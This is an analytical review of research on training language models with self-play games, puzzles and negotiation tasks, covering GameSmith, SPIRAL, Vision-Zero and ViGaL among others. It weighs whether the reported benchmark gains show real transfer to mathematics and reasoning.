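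Scores on some individual tests rose more. On LogiQA 2, a test of logical reasoning with four options per question, LLaMA-2 rose from 25.3%, about chance level, to 31.0%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, self-play on this game raised its score by 2.5 points. Prompting the untrained model to reason step by step raised it more, by 6.3 points.

Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2 on two word games without an adversary. One player asks questions to identify an object in 20 Questions and a city in Guess My City. Self-play on these games gave averages of 47.8 and 48.8, both below the starting model's 49.2. The researchers take this as evidence that competition matters.

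The games also differed in how many words or topics they covered. Adversarial Taboo used tens of thousands of words, while 20 Questions used a list of 168 everyday objects, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that Guess My City covers too narrow a range of topics. The low score for 20 Questions also came from imitation training, which reduced the average to 46.4 before self-play raised it by 1.4 points. The first round of self-play on Adversarial Taboo improved on its own imitation model by slightly more.

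Much of the drop after 20 Questions self-play was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the model scored about 8 points below its starting score. MMLU scores were unstable in this experiment. Training on instruction examples alone cut LLaMA-2's score from 45.8 to 35.2, and a second epoch brought it back to 44.2. When more of the same training reverses a loss, the loss is more likely to reflect how the model gives its answers than what it knows. On the other seven tests, the 20 Questions model averaged only 0.3 points below the starting model, while the model trained on one round of Adversarial Taboo averaged 2.1 points above it. This still favours the competitive game, but Adversarial Taboo's wider vocabulary could explain the difference.

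### From word games to social deduction

SPIRAL replaced SPAG's large fixed batches of games with continual updates and used newer models that write out their reasoning before each move. Experiments with other conversation games have given mixed results.

*Playpen* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven games, including several versions of Wordle and the ordinary, cooperative form of Taboo. The table compares training the model to imitate successful games with training it by reinforcement learning. The general questions combine MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, and the logic group contains questions on logic, cause and effect, and common sense.

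| Training | Unseen games | General questions | Logic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| Imitation | 22.5 | 30.0 | 39.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.9 | 41.5 | 39.4 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 31.8 | 42.8 | 33.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone made the model better at unfamiliar games but had almost no effect on the other tests. Training by imitation before reinforcement learning slightly raised the model's score on general questions but lowered its score on the logic group by nearly 6 points. Imitation alone lowered the general score by 12 points.

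This null result for conversation games doesn't fairly test the mechanism Liu and colleagues propose. The *Playpen* models didn't use chain-of-thought prompting, so training had little written reasoning to reinforce. The starting model may also matter. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SPIRAL's three games, its MMLU-Pro score rose by only 1.3 points and its average on the eight tests by 2.0.

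A social deduction game gave more positive results. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained vision-language models on a version of Who Is the Spy. Four civilians see a picture and a spy sees a blank one. Each player gives clues about the picture, and the civilians then vote on who the spy is. The spy has to work out what the picture shows from the others' clues, while the civilians have to sound convincing without revealing too much.

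The rewards for clues are zero-sum between the spy and the civilians as a group, but individual civilians also lose reward for attracting suspicion, so their interests only partly align. If three civilians vote for the spy and one votes for another civilian, the spy gets −0.275, the three unsuspected civilians get about 0.094 each, and the suspected one gets −0.006.

Voting has a separate reward of 1 for identifying the spy, −0.5 for answering "unclear", and −1 for a wrong vote. A random guess among the other four players also earns −0.5 on average, so a civilian with any useful evidence does better by guessing than by answering "unclear". Training alternated between clues and votes.

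The table shows average scores on six tests of visual mathematics and reasoning. For the first model, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of training images.

| Model and training pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, computer-generated objects | 41.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, charts | 41.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, photographs and other real images | 41.1 | 44.5 |
| InternVL3-8B, computer-generated objects | 34.7 | 36.5 |
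| InternVL3-14B, computer-generated objects | 45.9 | 47.4 |

The paper lists the average for charts as 43.3, but the six chart scores average 44.3. With the corrected average, the choice of picture made almost no difference.

Some of the gains come from training on the votes, which have known correct answers, rather than from self-play. On LogicVista, one of the six tests, alternating between clues and votes beat training on clues alone by 2 points and training on votes alone by 1. Learning to identify the spy from a fixed clue-giver's clues was therefore at least as useful as self-play on the clues. But LogicVista has only about 450 questions, so neither gap is reliable.

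Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Gobang, a board game in which players try to line up five pieces. They report that this training did not match the spy game's 3-point gain on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures. The result favours social deduction over a game much like tic-tac-toe, but one test is weak evidence, especially as training on tic-tac-toe worked well in SPIRAL.

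Some self-play games include mathematics problems. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) reports gains on GSM8K and MATH500, but its game uses problems from those benchmarks' training sets. The gains show that a game can be a useful way to practise mathematics, but not that skills learned in a game transfer to other tasks.

### Negotiation training and the missing comparison

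By 2026, researchers were training negotiation models with rewards closer to real economic gains. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter negotiator that captured more than double the share of a deal's value that much larger models did, including GPT-5.4. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) explains that the reward is hard to design partly because it has to cover both following the protocol and getting good terms. A model that formats every message correctly but accepts bad deals has failed. Liao and colleagues' results illustrate the problem, because their model mostly learned to complete deals.

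*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to games with hidden roles, Werewolf and Avalon, and separates the ability to work out other players' roles from the ability to influence their votes. A model could succeed at either by learning about people, the game's rules or reasoning in general, so game scores alone can't show whether the training would help with mathematics.

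No experiment above varies the payoff of a negotiation game and also measures the effect on general reasoning. Liao and colleagues varied the payoff, while Liu and colleagues tested general reasoning after training with a single, competitive payoff. An experiment that did both would train copies of one model, such as Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same negotiation game with $\lambda$ set to 1, 0 and −1. It would repeat the training several times at each setting, use the same number of moves each time, and evaluate every trained model on SPIRAL's eight tests.

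The rewards would also need rescaling, because one payoff could otherwise produce much larger updates than another. In Deal or No Deal, the cooperative reward can reach 19, while the strictly competitive rewards always average zero across the two players. A fourth copy, rewarded only for reaching a valid deal on any terms, would show how much of the gain comes from learning to follow the rules and finish the game.

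## GameSmith: more games of the same three kinds

The variety of games may matter more than the choice of game. Even if tic-tac-toe and poker teach much the same thing, a model that plays thirty games can't rely on habits that suit only one of them. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested this with GameSmith, which combines SPIRAL's three games with 26 written by a language model. All 29 are zero-sum.

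### Games written inside templates

A template is a game program with gaps. The fixed part deals the cards or draws the board, reads the moves and assigns the rewards. The language model fills the gaps with the rules of a new game. GameSmith has three templates, each built around one of SPIRAL's games.

| Template | Original game | What the language model writes | New games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid placement | Tic-tac-toe | legal squares, the effect of a placed mark, who has won | 13 |
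| Betting | Kuhn poker | how to rank a hand | 9 |
| Resource trading | Simple Negotiation | how to score a player's goods, and optionally which swaps are on offer | 4 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the games in two roles. As designer, it writes the rules in English and lists the settings that can vary, such as board size. As engineer, it turns the rules into code and has up to five attempts to fix code that fails a test.

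The trading template involves no conversation. On each turn, a player picks a swap from a printed menu, or accepts or refuses the opponent's offer. The player whose goods gain more in value wins, so Ann, from the earlier example, would still lose if she made the trade that doubles her own gain.

The tests look for bugs, which could make a game reward the wrong player. Most tests run two copies of a game from the same random starting point and compare them. For instance, swapping the opponent's hidden card for another must not change what a player sees before the cards are revealed. In the strictest test, Qwen3-32B writes its own version of the game from the same rules, without seeing GPT-5's code, and the two programs must agree on the results of 60 games. Li and colleagues planted bugs in 30 copies of SPIRAL's games, and the tests caught all of them. Only the comparison with Qwen3-32B's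 version caught the bugs that swapped the winner and loser.

This is stricter than earlier work. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,000 games for testing other models. They kept 126, but compared the code with the rules for only ten, by hand. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tried to have language models write puzzle generators, but found the quality hard to maintain and built 400 by hand instead.

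One of GameSmith's tests doesn't match the reward used in training. GameSmith checks that a trading game is playable by having a simple program play both sides, and requires at least one trade every two games on average. The program accepts any trade that raises its own score, while a model rewarded for winning should refuse trades that help its opponent more than itself. The test shows that mutually beneficial trades exist, but trained players may still refuse them.

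GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and 75 passed the replay tests. Of those 75, 26 entered the collection, and the logs show that 5 were rejected at a later stage. There is no record in the logs of what happened to the other 44.

Each game and its variants form a family. Of the 336 variants in the 29 families, 86 change a rule, 77 change the size of the game and 173 change only the notation, such as the symbols on the board. Some rule changes also make little difference, as the share of games whose outcome they altered ranged from 2% to 100%. The number of families is therefore a better measure of variety than the number of variants.

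### Two generated games

In Modular Sum Showdown, a betting game, players add up the ranks of their cards, divide by a fixed number and keep the remainder. The higher remainder wins. If the fixed number is 7, a 5 and a 6 add up to 11 and score 4. They lose to a 2 and a 4, which add up to 6 and score 6. A player facing a bet has to work out the remainder for each hand the opponent might hold.

Bitwise XOR High has a stranger scoring rule. Players write the ranks of their two cards in binary, then write 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match. Ranks 6 and 7 are 110 and 111, which differ only in the last digit, so the hand scores 001, or 1. Ranks 1 and 4 are 001 and 100, so that hand scores 101, or 5. In a deck with one card of each rank from 0 to 7, the two highest cards therefore make one of the weakest possible hands.

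The betting in both games resembles ordinary poker, and only the way hands are valued is different. Many of the grid games need no such arithmetic. In Cross-Exception Misère, for example, both players place the same mark, and whoever completes a line loses.

### Imitation before self-play

SPIRAL's main runs applied self-play directly to the starting model, but GameSmith first trains the smaller model by distillation on games that Qwen3-32B plays against itself. The smaller model then plays against itself.

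The scores below are averages for Qwen3-4B-Base over 13 tests: five in mathematics, MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and six from BIG-Bench Hard.

| Stage | SPIRAL's three games | GameSmith's 29 families |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| After distillation | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| After self-play with RAE | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| After self-play with CRAB | not run | 64.9 |

With GameSmith's games, distillation added 17.0 points. Self-play then added 2.4 with CRAB, a new way of calculating advantages, and 0.2 with RAE, SPIRAL's method. Even with CRAB, nearly nine tenths of the total gain came from imitating a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. Distillation uses no reward, so at that stage the games' zero-sum structure can affect the smaller model only through how Qwen3-32B reasons when it plays them.

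In the later version of SPIRAL, by contrast, Liu and colleagues reported a larger gain from self-play alone (10.5 points) than from distillation on the same three games (5.7 points).

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Both papers use MATH500, AIME 2024, OlympiadBench, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. (They also share Minerva, but the scores for similar distilled models differ by nine points, which suggests that the two groups graded it differently.)

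| Training | Average on the five shared tests |
|---|---|
| Distillation, SPIRAL's games, in SPIRAL | 42.9 |
| Distillation, SPIRAL's games, in GameSmith | 44.0 |
| Distillation, GameSmith's games | 48.6 |
| Self-play alone, SPIRAL's games, in SPIRAL | 47.7 |

On these tests, self-play on three games without a teacher did about as well as distillation from 29 families of games. Li and colleagues ran self-play only on models that had already been through distillation, so their 2.4-point gain doesn't show how much self-play would have improved the starting model.

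They also tested each self-play run at several points and reported the score from one selected point, but took the distillation scores from the end of training. This slightly favours self-play. The difference matters little for CRAB, which stayed above its starting score at every point they tested on this model. RAE, however, was below its starting score for most of the run, so its 0.2-point gain is best treated as zero.

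### CRAB

RAE keeps a separate expected result for every variant and player position. That works for three games, but with hundreds of variants, the model plays each one only a few times per run. If the expected result starts at zero and keeps 95% of its old value after each game, five games move it only 23% of the way to the true average. Until it gets close to that average, training partly rewards the model for being assigned the better position.

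CRAB combines two estimates of the expected result:

$$b = \frac{(K-1)\,\bar y + \kappa\, m}{(K-1)+\kappa}$$

$K$ is the number of plays of this game from this seat in the current batch, and $\bar y$ is the average result of the other $K-1$ plays. Games that differ only in notation count as the same game. The prediction $m$ is based on results from all earlier batches and depends on the game's rules, its size and the seat, so it exists even for a variant the model has never played.

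The main runs played each sampled variant five times and set $\kappa$ to 4, which gives equal weight to the prediction and the average result of the other four plays. If that average were 0.5 and the prediction were 0.1, the expected result would be 0.3, and a win would have an advantage of 0.7. CRAB then subtracts half of the estimated value of the player's current position, so a win from a strong position earns less credit.

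On a frozen copy of the model, Li and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.10 for the combined estimate, compared with 0.24 for the batch average and 0.13 for the prediction. CRAB also led to higher test scores than RAE on all four models they trained, by 0.5 to 2.2 points, and again on all four when they played each variant only once per step. These gaps are small for single runs. Two CRAB runs that differed only in how they set $\kappa$ were up to 1.7 points apart at the same step, which Li and colleagues treat as noise. But CRAB scored higher in all eight comparisons, which suggests that the improvement is real.

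More games also help self-play by keeping draws rare. If every reasonable move leads to a draw, the model can't learn from the result which reasoning was better. On SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from 7% to 25% during training, probably because the model learned to play tic-tac-toe safely. On GameSmith's games with CRAB, the share fell from 7% to 5%.

### Controls at the same budget

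Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three other sets of Qwen3-32B's output. One came from SPIRAL's games. Another, with the same total number of tokens, contained correct solutions to ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics. The last contained the moves from GameSmith's games without the reasoning.

| Tests | Starting model | GameSmith's games | SPIRAL's games | Non-game problems | Moves only |
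|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 45.7 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 10.7 |
| Knowledge | 42.9 | 49.6 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 34.5 |
| Logic | 54.9 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 50.9 |
| Spatial and state tracking | 59.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 33.1 |
| Average of 13 tests | 45.5 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 28.8 |

Training on non-game problems produced a gain 90% as large as GameSmith's, and training on SPIRAL's three games produced one 89% as large. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the new games, or on games at all. All three training sets contain reasoning written by Qwen3-32B.

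Training on good moves didn't help without the reasoning that led to them. The moves-only model learned to answer immediately, which it did in 99.9% of its replies, and performed far below the starting model.

Other work on distillation supports the same reading. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports training several models, including Qwen3-4B-Base, on solutions to mathematics problems. Models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained only on correct ones. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), changing the numbers in a solution did little harm, but inserting, deleting or shuffling its steps did a lot of harm. If a model mainly learns how to organise a long piece of reasoning, many different games, and many things other than games, could teach that skill equally well.

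GameSmith's 1.7-point lead over non-game problems may also come partly from its longer training examples. The non-game set lists 40,042 solutions, and GameSmith has 8,208 records. If both contain the same number of tokens, the game records are about five times as long. Every run took roughly the same number of training steps, with 32 examples per step, so the GameSmith model would have trained on about five times as much text in total, repeating its smaller set eight times. More training on long reasoning could explain a lead in contest mathematics. Non-game problems also worked better than games for Mistral-Nemo, one of the other models.

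### More families or more kinds

Li and colleagues tested the effect of variety directly by keeping the amount of training data fixed and changing the number of families. The average rose from 59.1 with 4 families to 63.5 with 23, with the largest increase between 4 and 8. They repeated each setting with three different selections of families, so the result is more reliable than a comparison of single runs.

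Increasing the amount of data had less effect. With all 29 families, the average reached 62.3 at about 1,000 examples and then stayed flat.

However, scores may have risen with the number of families partly because larger sets covered more templates. The three original games and the 26 new ones make 14 grid families, 10 betting families and 5 trading families. If Li and colleagues chose families at random, a set of four would include all three templates about 38% of the time, and a set of eight about 81% of the time. Scores also rose most between four and eight families. Training on SPIRAL's three games, one from each template, gave a score of 60.6, higher than the average for four families. A fair test would keep the mix of templates constant while adding families, for example by comparing one, two and four games from each template.

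Zeng and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety in single-player puzzles. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 puzzle generators, and accuracy on 50 unseen generators rose with each increase. More data can't explain the rise, because a single generator can produce unlimited problems. But the unseen puzzles came from the same collection, so this is evidence of transfer between puzzles, not to ordinary mathematics tests.

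Other results suggest that the number of separate games or problems matters little. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training on combinations of 50 problem generators, with the output of one feeding into another, worked about as well as using 300 separate ones. Yu and colleagues found almost no difference between sampling 128 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems and 4 solutions to each of 16,000. All their problems came from one mathematics collection, much as GameSmith's families all come from three templates. Adding more games or problems of the same kind may quickly stop helping, even when a new kind would still help.

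### Which skills improved

Distillation from GameSmith's games raised logic scores by 28.5 points, spatial and state tracking by 18.9, mathematics by 13.2 and knowledge by 6.7. Li and colleagues point out that the largest gains match the skills used most in the games, which are drawing conclusions from stated rules and tracking a position as it changes.

The non-game problems produced the same order, with gains of 29.2, 20.9, 8.1 and 4.5 points. This isn't surprising, because they included logic and spatial problems, but it means the pattern is not specific to games.

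The logic gain also comes from only one kind of task. In two of the three logic tests, the model has to put three or five objects in order from a list of clues, and scores on these rose by 44 and 45 points. In the third, Web of Lies, the model has to decide whether a person is telling the truth given what others say about them, and the score fell from 75.1 to 71.4.

The six tests from BIG-Bench Hard, which make up the logic and spatial groups, account for nearly two thirds of the 17-point gain in the overall average. Self-play with CRAB then raised the logic score by another 6.5 points, which accounted for 1.5 of the 2.4 points it added to the overall average.

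### Arithmetic in the scoring rules

With GameSmith's extra games, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 6.1 points higher in mathematics and 1.3 points higher in knowledge than with SPIRAL's games, but its logic and spatial scores were slightly lower. The mathematics gain is more reliable than the differences between single games in SPIRAL because it includes gains of 6.0 points on MATH500 and 7.9 on OlympiadBench, which have hundreds of questions each.

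Li and colleagues attribute it to arithmetic. Qwen3-32B has to calculate while playing games such as Modular Sum Showdown, and they argue that the original games don't require this. Their explanation is plausible, but several of their results are evidence against it.

SPIRAL's trading game already involves arithmetic. A player's score is the sum of each good's quantity times its value, and a typical swap in the template exchanges eight units with a base value of 5 for one with a base value of 40. The new games have more varied calculations.

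The advantage was also much smaller on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where GameSmith's games beat SPIRAL's by 1.1 points in mathematics, compared with 4.6 in logic. The larger model may have had less to learn about arithmetic, although it still got only half of the mathematics questions right.

The results on individual tests don't fit well either. On Minerva, GameSmith's games beat SPIRAL's by 2.0 points on the 4B model, the smallest lead on any of the five mathematics tests, and did 2.8 points worse on the 8B model. Practice at calculation should help on Minerva, because it has many science problems with numerical answers.

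If numerical content were the main cause, the non-game problems should have raised mathematics scores more than GameSmith did. Competition mathematics makes up 43% of the non-game problems, so they contain far more relevant calculation than any card game, but they raised scores by 8.1 points, compared with 13.2 for GameSmith. Longer reasoning with more cases to check is at least as good an explanation, since a player in Bitwise XOR High has to work through many possible hands.

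Li and colleagues could separate the two explanations by training one model on the 13 new grid games and another on the 9 new betting games, with equal amounts of text. If arithmetic matters, the model trained on betting games should do better in mathematics. The test would take little compute, as their 16 distillation runs took about 360 GPU hours, or about 22 each.

### Results by template

The same experiment would show which of the three kinds of game transfers best, but Li and colleagues report no reasoning scores by template. They break down only playing strength this way. To measure it, they had each model play Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 54 variants left out of training and counted the share of best-of-three series it won.

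| Training | Betting | Grid | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, SPIRAL's games | 34.1% | 12.8% | 32.7% |
| Distillation, GameSmith's games | 40.1% | 36.8% | 43.6% |
| Distillation and self-play, SPIRAL's games | 36.2% | 18.4% | 51.0% |
| Distillation and self-play, GameSmith's games | 40.7% | 40.6% | 48.7% |

The columns show the games in the test, so they don't measure what training on each template contributed. The GameSmith models had also practised other variants of the same families, which gave them an advantage. The large gap in grid games is partly due to rule-following. After self-play, the model trained on SPIRAL's games lost a quarter of its grid games by choosing an occupied square or writing too much.

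Because all 29 games are zero-sum, GameSmith can't compare payoff structures. But the reward code is in the fixed part of the template, so one change to the trading template would make all five trading games mixed-motive or cooperative without changing their scoring rules or menus.

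## Single-player games and puzzles: transfer without an opponent

All the games in SPIRAL, MARSHAL and GameSmith have two players, so those experiments can't show whether a model needs an opponent. Training on puzzles can test this, because a program rewards the model for correctly solving problems with known solutions. If mathematics scores still rise, an opponent isn't essential.

### Knights and knaves

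*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than 5,000 puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave.

Suppose Zoey is a knight. Her statement is true, so Oliver is a knave. Both halves of Oliver's "if and only if" statement are then false, which makes the whole statement true, but a knave can't say anything true. Zoey must therefore be a knave. Her statement is false, so Oliver is a knight, and his statement is true, as a knight's must be.

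The solver assumes something, works out the consequences and drops the assumption if it leads to a contradiction. This is the case analysis that Liu and colleagues found in poker, and many proofs also use it. The training puzzles had three to seven people. Seven people allow 128 combinations of knights and knaves, so it helps to find contradictions that rule out many at once.

A reply in the right format earned 1 point, and any other reply lost 1. A correct answer earned 2 more, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. After 3,600 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M solved 89% of test puzzles, up from 19%. On puzzles with eight people, a size it had never trained on, its success rate rose from 1% to 67%.

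On mathematics, Xie and colleagues report relative gains of 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and 38% on AMC problems from 2022 and 2023. Relative gains look large when the starting score is low. For example, a model that went from solving 8 of the 120 AIME problems to solving 18 would have improved by 125%. Still, both scores rose together during training, although the model had no opponent and the puzzles contained no mathematics problems.

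### Seven puzzles compared

In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment to SPIRAL's with puzzles instead of games, training the same model separately on each of seven puzzles and once on all seven together. The puzzles include nonograms, where the solver fills in a grid from clues about the runs of filled squares in each row and column; cryptarithms, where letters stand for digits in a sum; zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house; and a graph puzzle, where the solver determines whether a network is connected.

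The table groups the seven mathematics tests by size. AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and Gaokao 2024 (a Chinese university entrance exam) have 161 questions in total. The other four, GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Minerva, have about 7,300.

| Training | All seven tests | Three small tests | Four larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Nonogram | 46.8 | 38.8 | 52.8 |
| Knights and knaves | 45.7 | 35.7 | 53.3 |
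| Graph connectivity | 45.3 | 33.4 | 54.2 |
| Magic square | 45.2 | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| Cryptarithm | 45.0 | 33.9 | 53.3 |
| Sudoku | 44.9 | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| Zebra puzzle | 44.0 | 31.5 | 53.3 |
| All seven puzzles | 48.2 | 40.8 | 53.7 |

Every trained model did slightly worse than the starting model on the larger tests. The improvement in the overall average comes entirely from the smaller tests, where the model trained on all seven puzzles answered 71 questions correctly, compared with 53 for the starting model. Thirteen of the 18 additional correct answers were on the Gaokao. That is too many to dismiss as luck, but a gain on one exam doesn't show that the puzzles improved the model's mathematical ability in general.

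Nonograms, which reveal a picture, raised the average most, while cryptarithms and magic squares, the two puzzles that need the most arithmetic, raised it by less than a point. These scores also don't support matching puzzles to fields of mathematics. Wong and colleagues argue that number puzzles strengthen algebra and number theory, but they credit part of this to Kakuro, which isn't among their seven puzzles.

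### Snake and Rotation

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and pictures, on two arcade-style games, using a method called ViGaL.

Snake is played on a ten-by-ten board with two snakes and some apples. In training, the model sees single positions from games in which a small neural network played both snakes, so it never plays a full game or faces an opponent. For each position, it has to name any moves that would kill its snake and the best move, which brings the snake safely closer to an apple. In Rotation, the model sees an object before and after a turn and decides whether the turn was 90 or 180 degrees. In both games, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the right format earns 0.1. Each game supplied about 36,000 examples.

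The table compares ViGaL with MM-Eureka, which started from the same model but was trained on mathematics problems with pictures. The mathematics column averages scores on MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision. CLEVR+ tests arithmetic and spatial reasoning about scenes of simple objects.

| Training | Mathematics | GeoMath | Geometry3K | CLEVR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 54.9 |
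| Snake | 49.4 | 49.9 | 60.0 | 82.6 |
| Rotation | 49.3 | 51.7 | 64.1 | 80.7 |
| Both games | 50.6 | 51.0 | 63.3 | 81.7 |
| Mathematics (MM-Eureka) | 50.1 | 53.1 | 3.8 | 79.3 |

Training on both games raised the mathematics average by 2.9 points, about as much as training on mathematics did (2.4). Xie and colleagues also report a 28.7-point lead over MM-Eureka in geometry, but it comes from MM-Eureka's score of 3.8 on Geometry3K. MM-Eureka scored 53.1 on GeoMath, ahead of the game-trained model, so it probably gave its Geometry3K answers in a form the scoring program couldn't parse.

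Training on games and then on mathematics also worked well. The ViGaL model's average rose to 51.8 after further training on MM-Eureka's mathematics data.

### Which game helped with which problems

ViGaL tests the link between games and skills directly on mathematics problems, whereas SPIRAL tested it only through unseen games and samples of reasoning. On MathVerse, the Snake model did better than the Rotation model on problems about algebraic expressions and coordinates, while the Rotation model did better on angles and lengths. This pattern fits the games, since Snake is played on a coordinate grid and Rotation is about angles. The Rotation model also did better on both geometry tests, by 1.8 and 4.1 points. A model trained on both games improved on its starting score across MathVerse's fields.

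However, the mathematics in the prompts, rather than the games, may explain the pattern. The Snake prompt includes an explanation of the coordinate system and an instruction to find the nearest apple by Manhattan distance, the number of steps along the grid. The Rotation prompt includes hints about measuring angles, polar coordinates and rotation matrices. One hint incorrectly gives (−1, 3) instead of (1, −3) as the result of applying the matrix for a clockwise quarter turn to (3, 1). A model that writes about coordinates in thousands of examples might get better at coordinate problems whatever game it plays.

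Xie and colleagues trained versions of the Snake model with parts of the method changed, including one without the hints:

| Version of Snake training | Mathematics | CLEVR+ | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
| Full method | 49.4 | 82.6 | 55.0 |
| No reasoning hints | 48.0 | 80.4 | 50.1 |
| Best move only | 48.2 | 80.4 | 50.2 |
| No limit on snake length | 48.8 | 81.4 | 51.8 |
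| 16,000 positions | 48.9 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Text without pictures | 48.5 | 80.1 | 50.3 |
| Random moves marked as correct | 47.5 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| Imitation | 38.0 | 71.5 | 32.1 |

Training on Snake raised the mathematics average by 1.7 points with the hints and 0.3 points without them. Rotation depended on the hints less, and its gain fell from 1.6 points to 1.2. The comparison by field used models trained with hints, so repeating it without them would show whether the game or the hints produced the pattern.

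Rewarding random moves removed nearly all the gains, even though the model still had to write its reasoning and answer in the same format. Practice at the format therefore can't explain much of the improvement, which depended on learning which moves were good. Training the model to imitate correct moves from recorded positions lowered its mathematics score by almost 10 points, perhaps because the data included no written reasoning. GameSmith's moves-only training did similar damage.

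*TRON* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that training on a task helps most with similar problems. It trained specialists on separate visual abilities and compared them on ten benchmarks. The specialist whose training most resembled the benchmark came first on only one of them. The mathematics specialist gained 20 points on a maze task.

### Reasoning habits from puzzles

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four grid puzzles to find out what would carry over to other problems. The model first imitated a stronger model's correct solutions and then learned by reinforcement. They tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult competition problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded. This measure shows whether the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. A higher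 score on single attempts could also mean that it solves the same problems more reliably.

| Stage | Solved | Guesses to test, per solution | Backtracking, per solution | Checks, per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.1 |
| After imitation | 23 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 29 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.6 |

Imitating puzzle solutions led the model to guess, check and backtrack in mathematics, where it had hardly done so before. Reinforcement learning then produced longer chains of calculation and checking but much less guessing and backtracking. Giving extra reward to correct solutions that the earlier model would have been unlikely to write restored some of the guessing and backtracking, and the resulting model solved 36 problems.

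The increase from 16 to 36 is too large to be luck, though the steps of six or seven problems are less certain. On HMMT, another contest, the final model improved less over the imitation stage, solving about 61 of 123 problems compared with 57. The habits may also have come more from the stronger model than from the puzzles, since they first appeared during the imitation stage.

In ViGaL, by contrast, the starting model solved more MathVista problems than the game-trained one with enough attempts at each problem. Training on Snake and Rotation seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

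### A hundred games against mathematics and code

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made the most informative comparison between games and other training in *GlyphBench*. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 single-player games, including mazes, dungeons and simplified Atari games, drawn as grids of text symbols. They trained a second copy on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems, with the same learning method and settings. They then tested all the models on 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles in areas such as algebra, graphs and geometry.

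| Training | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| 100 games | 63.5% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.3% |
| 100 programming problems | 59.0% |

Training on games worked best, but its lead over training on mathematics was only 1.2 points and depended on letting the models write up to about 32,000 tokens. The mathematics model was ahead at limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. The comparison also favoured the games because they produced new situations throughout training, while the mathematics model saw the same 100 problems repeatedly.

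Much of the gain may come from the model finishing more of its answers. The starting model ran out of space in 22.6% of its replies, and the game-trained model in 6.5%. Getting a little under half of the extra finished replies right would account for the 7.4-point gain. The test also has faults. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, found serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks, including one that gives full marks for any answer that isn't blank.

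The game-trained model scored 78.4% on 183 problems from AIME and HMMT, with four attempts at each, compared with 78.6% before training. Its reasoning gains therefore didn't extend to contest mathematics, at least for a model that was already good at it.

Training on fewer kinds of game may transfer less. In *Gym-V* (2026), training on a multi-turn visual game mostly improved performance on that game and sometimes lowered it on another. Training on one category of single-turn puzzles transferred better, although geometry puzzles helped least and lowered some other scores. In *ReSyn* (2026), using more kinds of generated puzzle improved results even when the number of problems stayed the same.

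### Difficulty that rises without an opponent

Self-play has the advantage that the opponent gets harder to beat as the learner improves. Zeng and colleagues achieved a similar effect in RLVE by adjusting the difficulty of each of its 400 puzzle generators. In a sorting task, for example, a higher level means a longer list. When the model solves at least 90% of problems at the hardest level in use, the program adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest.

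This worked better than a fixed range of difficulty. With only easy problems, the model soon solved everything and stopped learning. With a wide range, most problems were too easy or too hard to teach it much.

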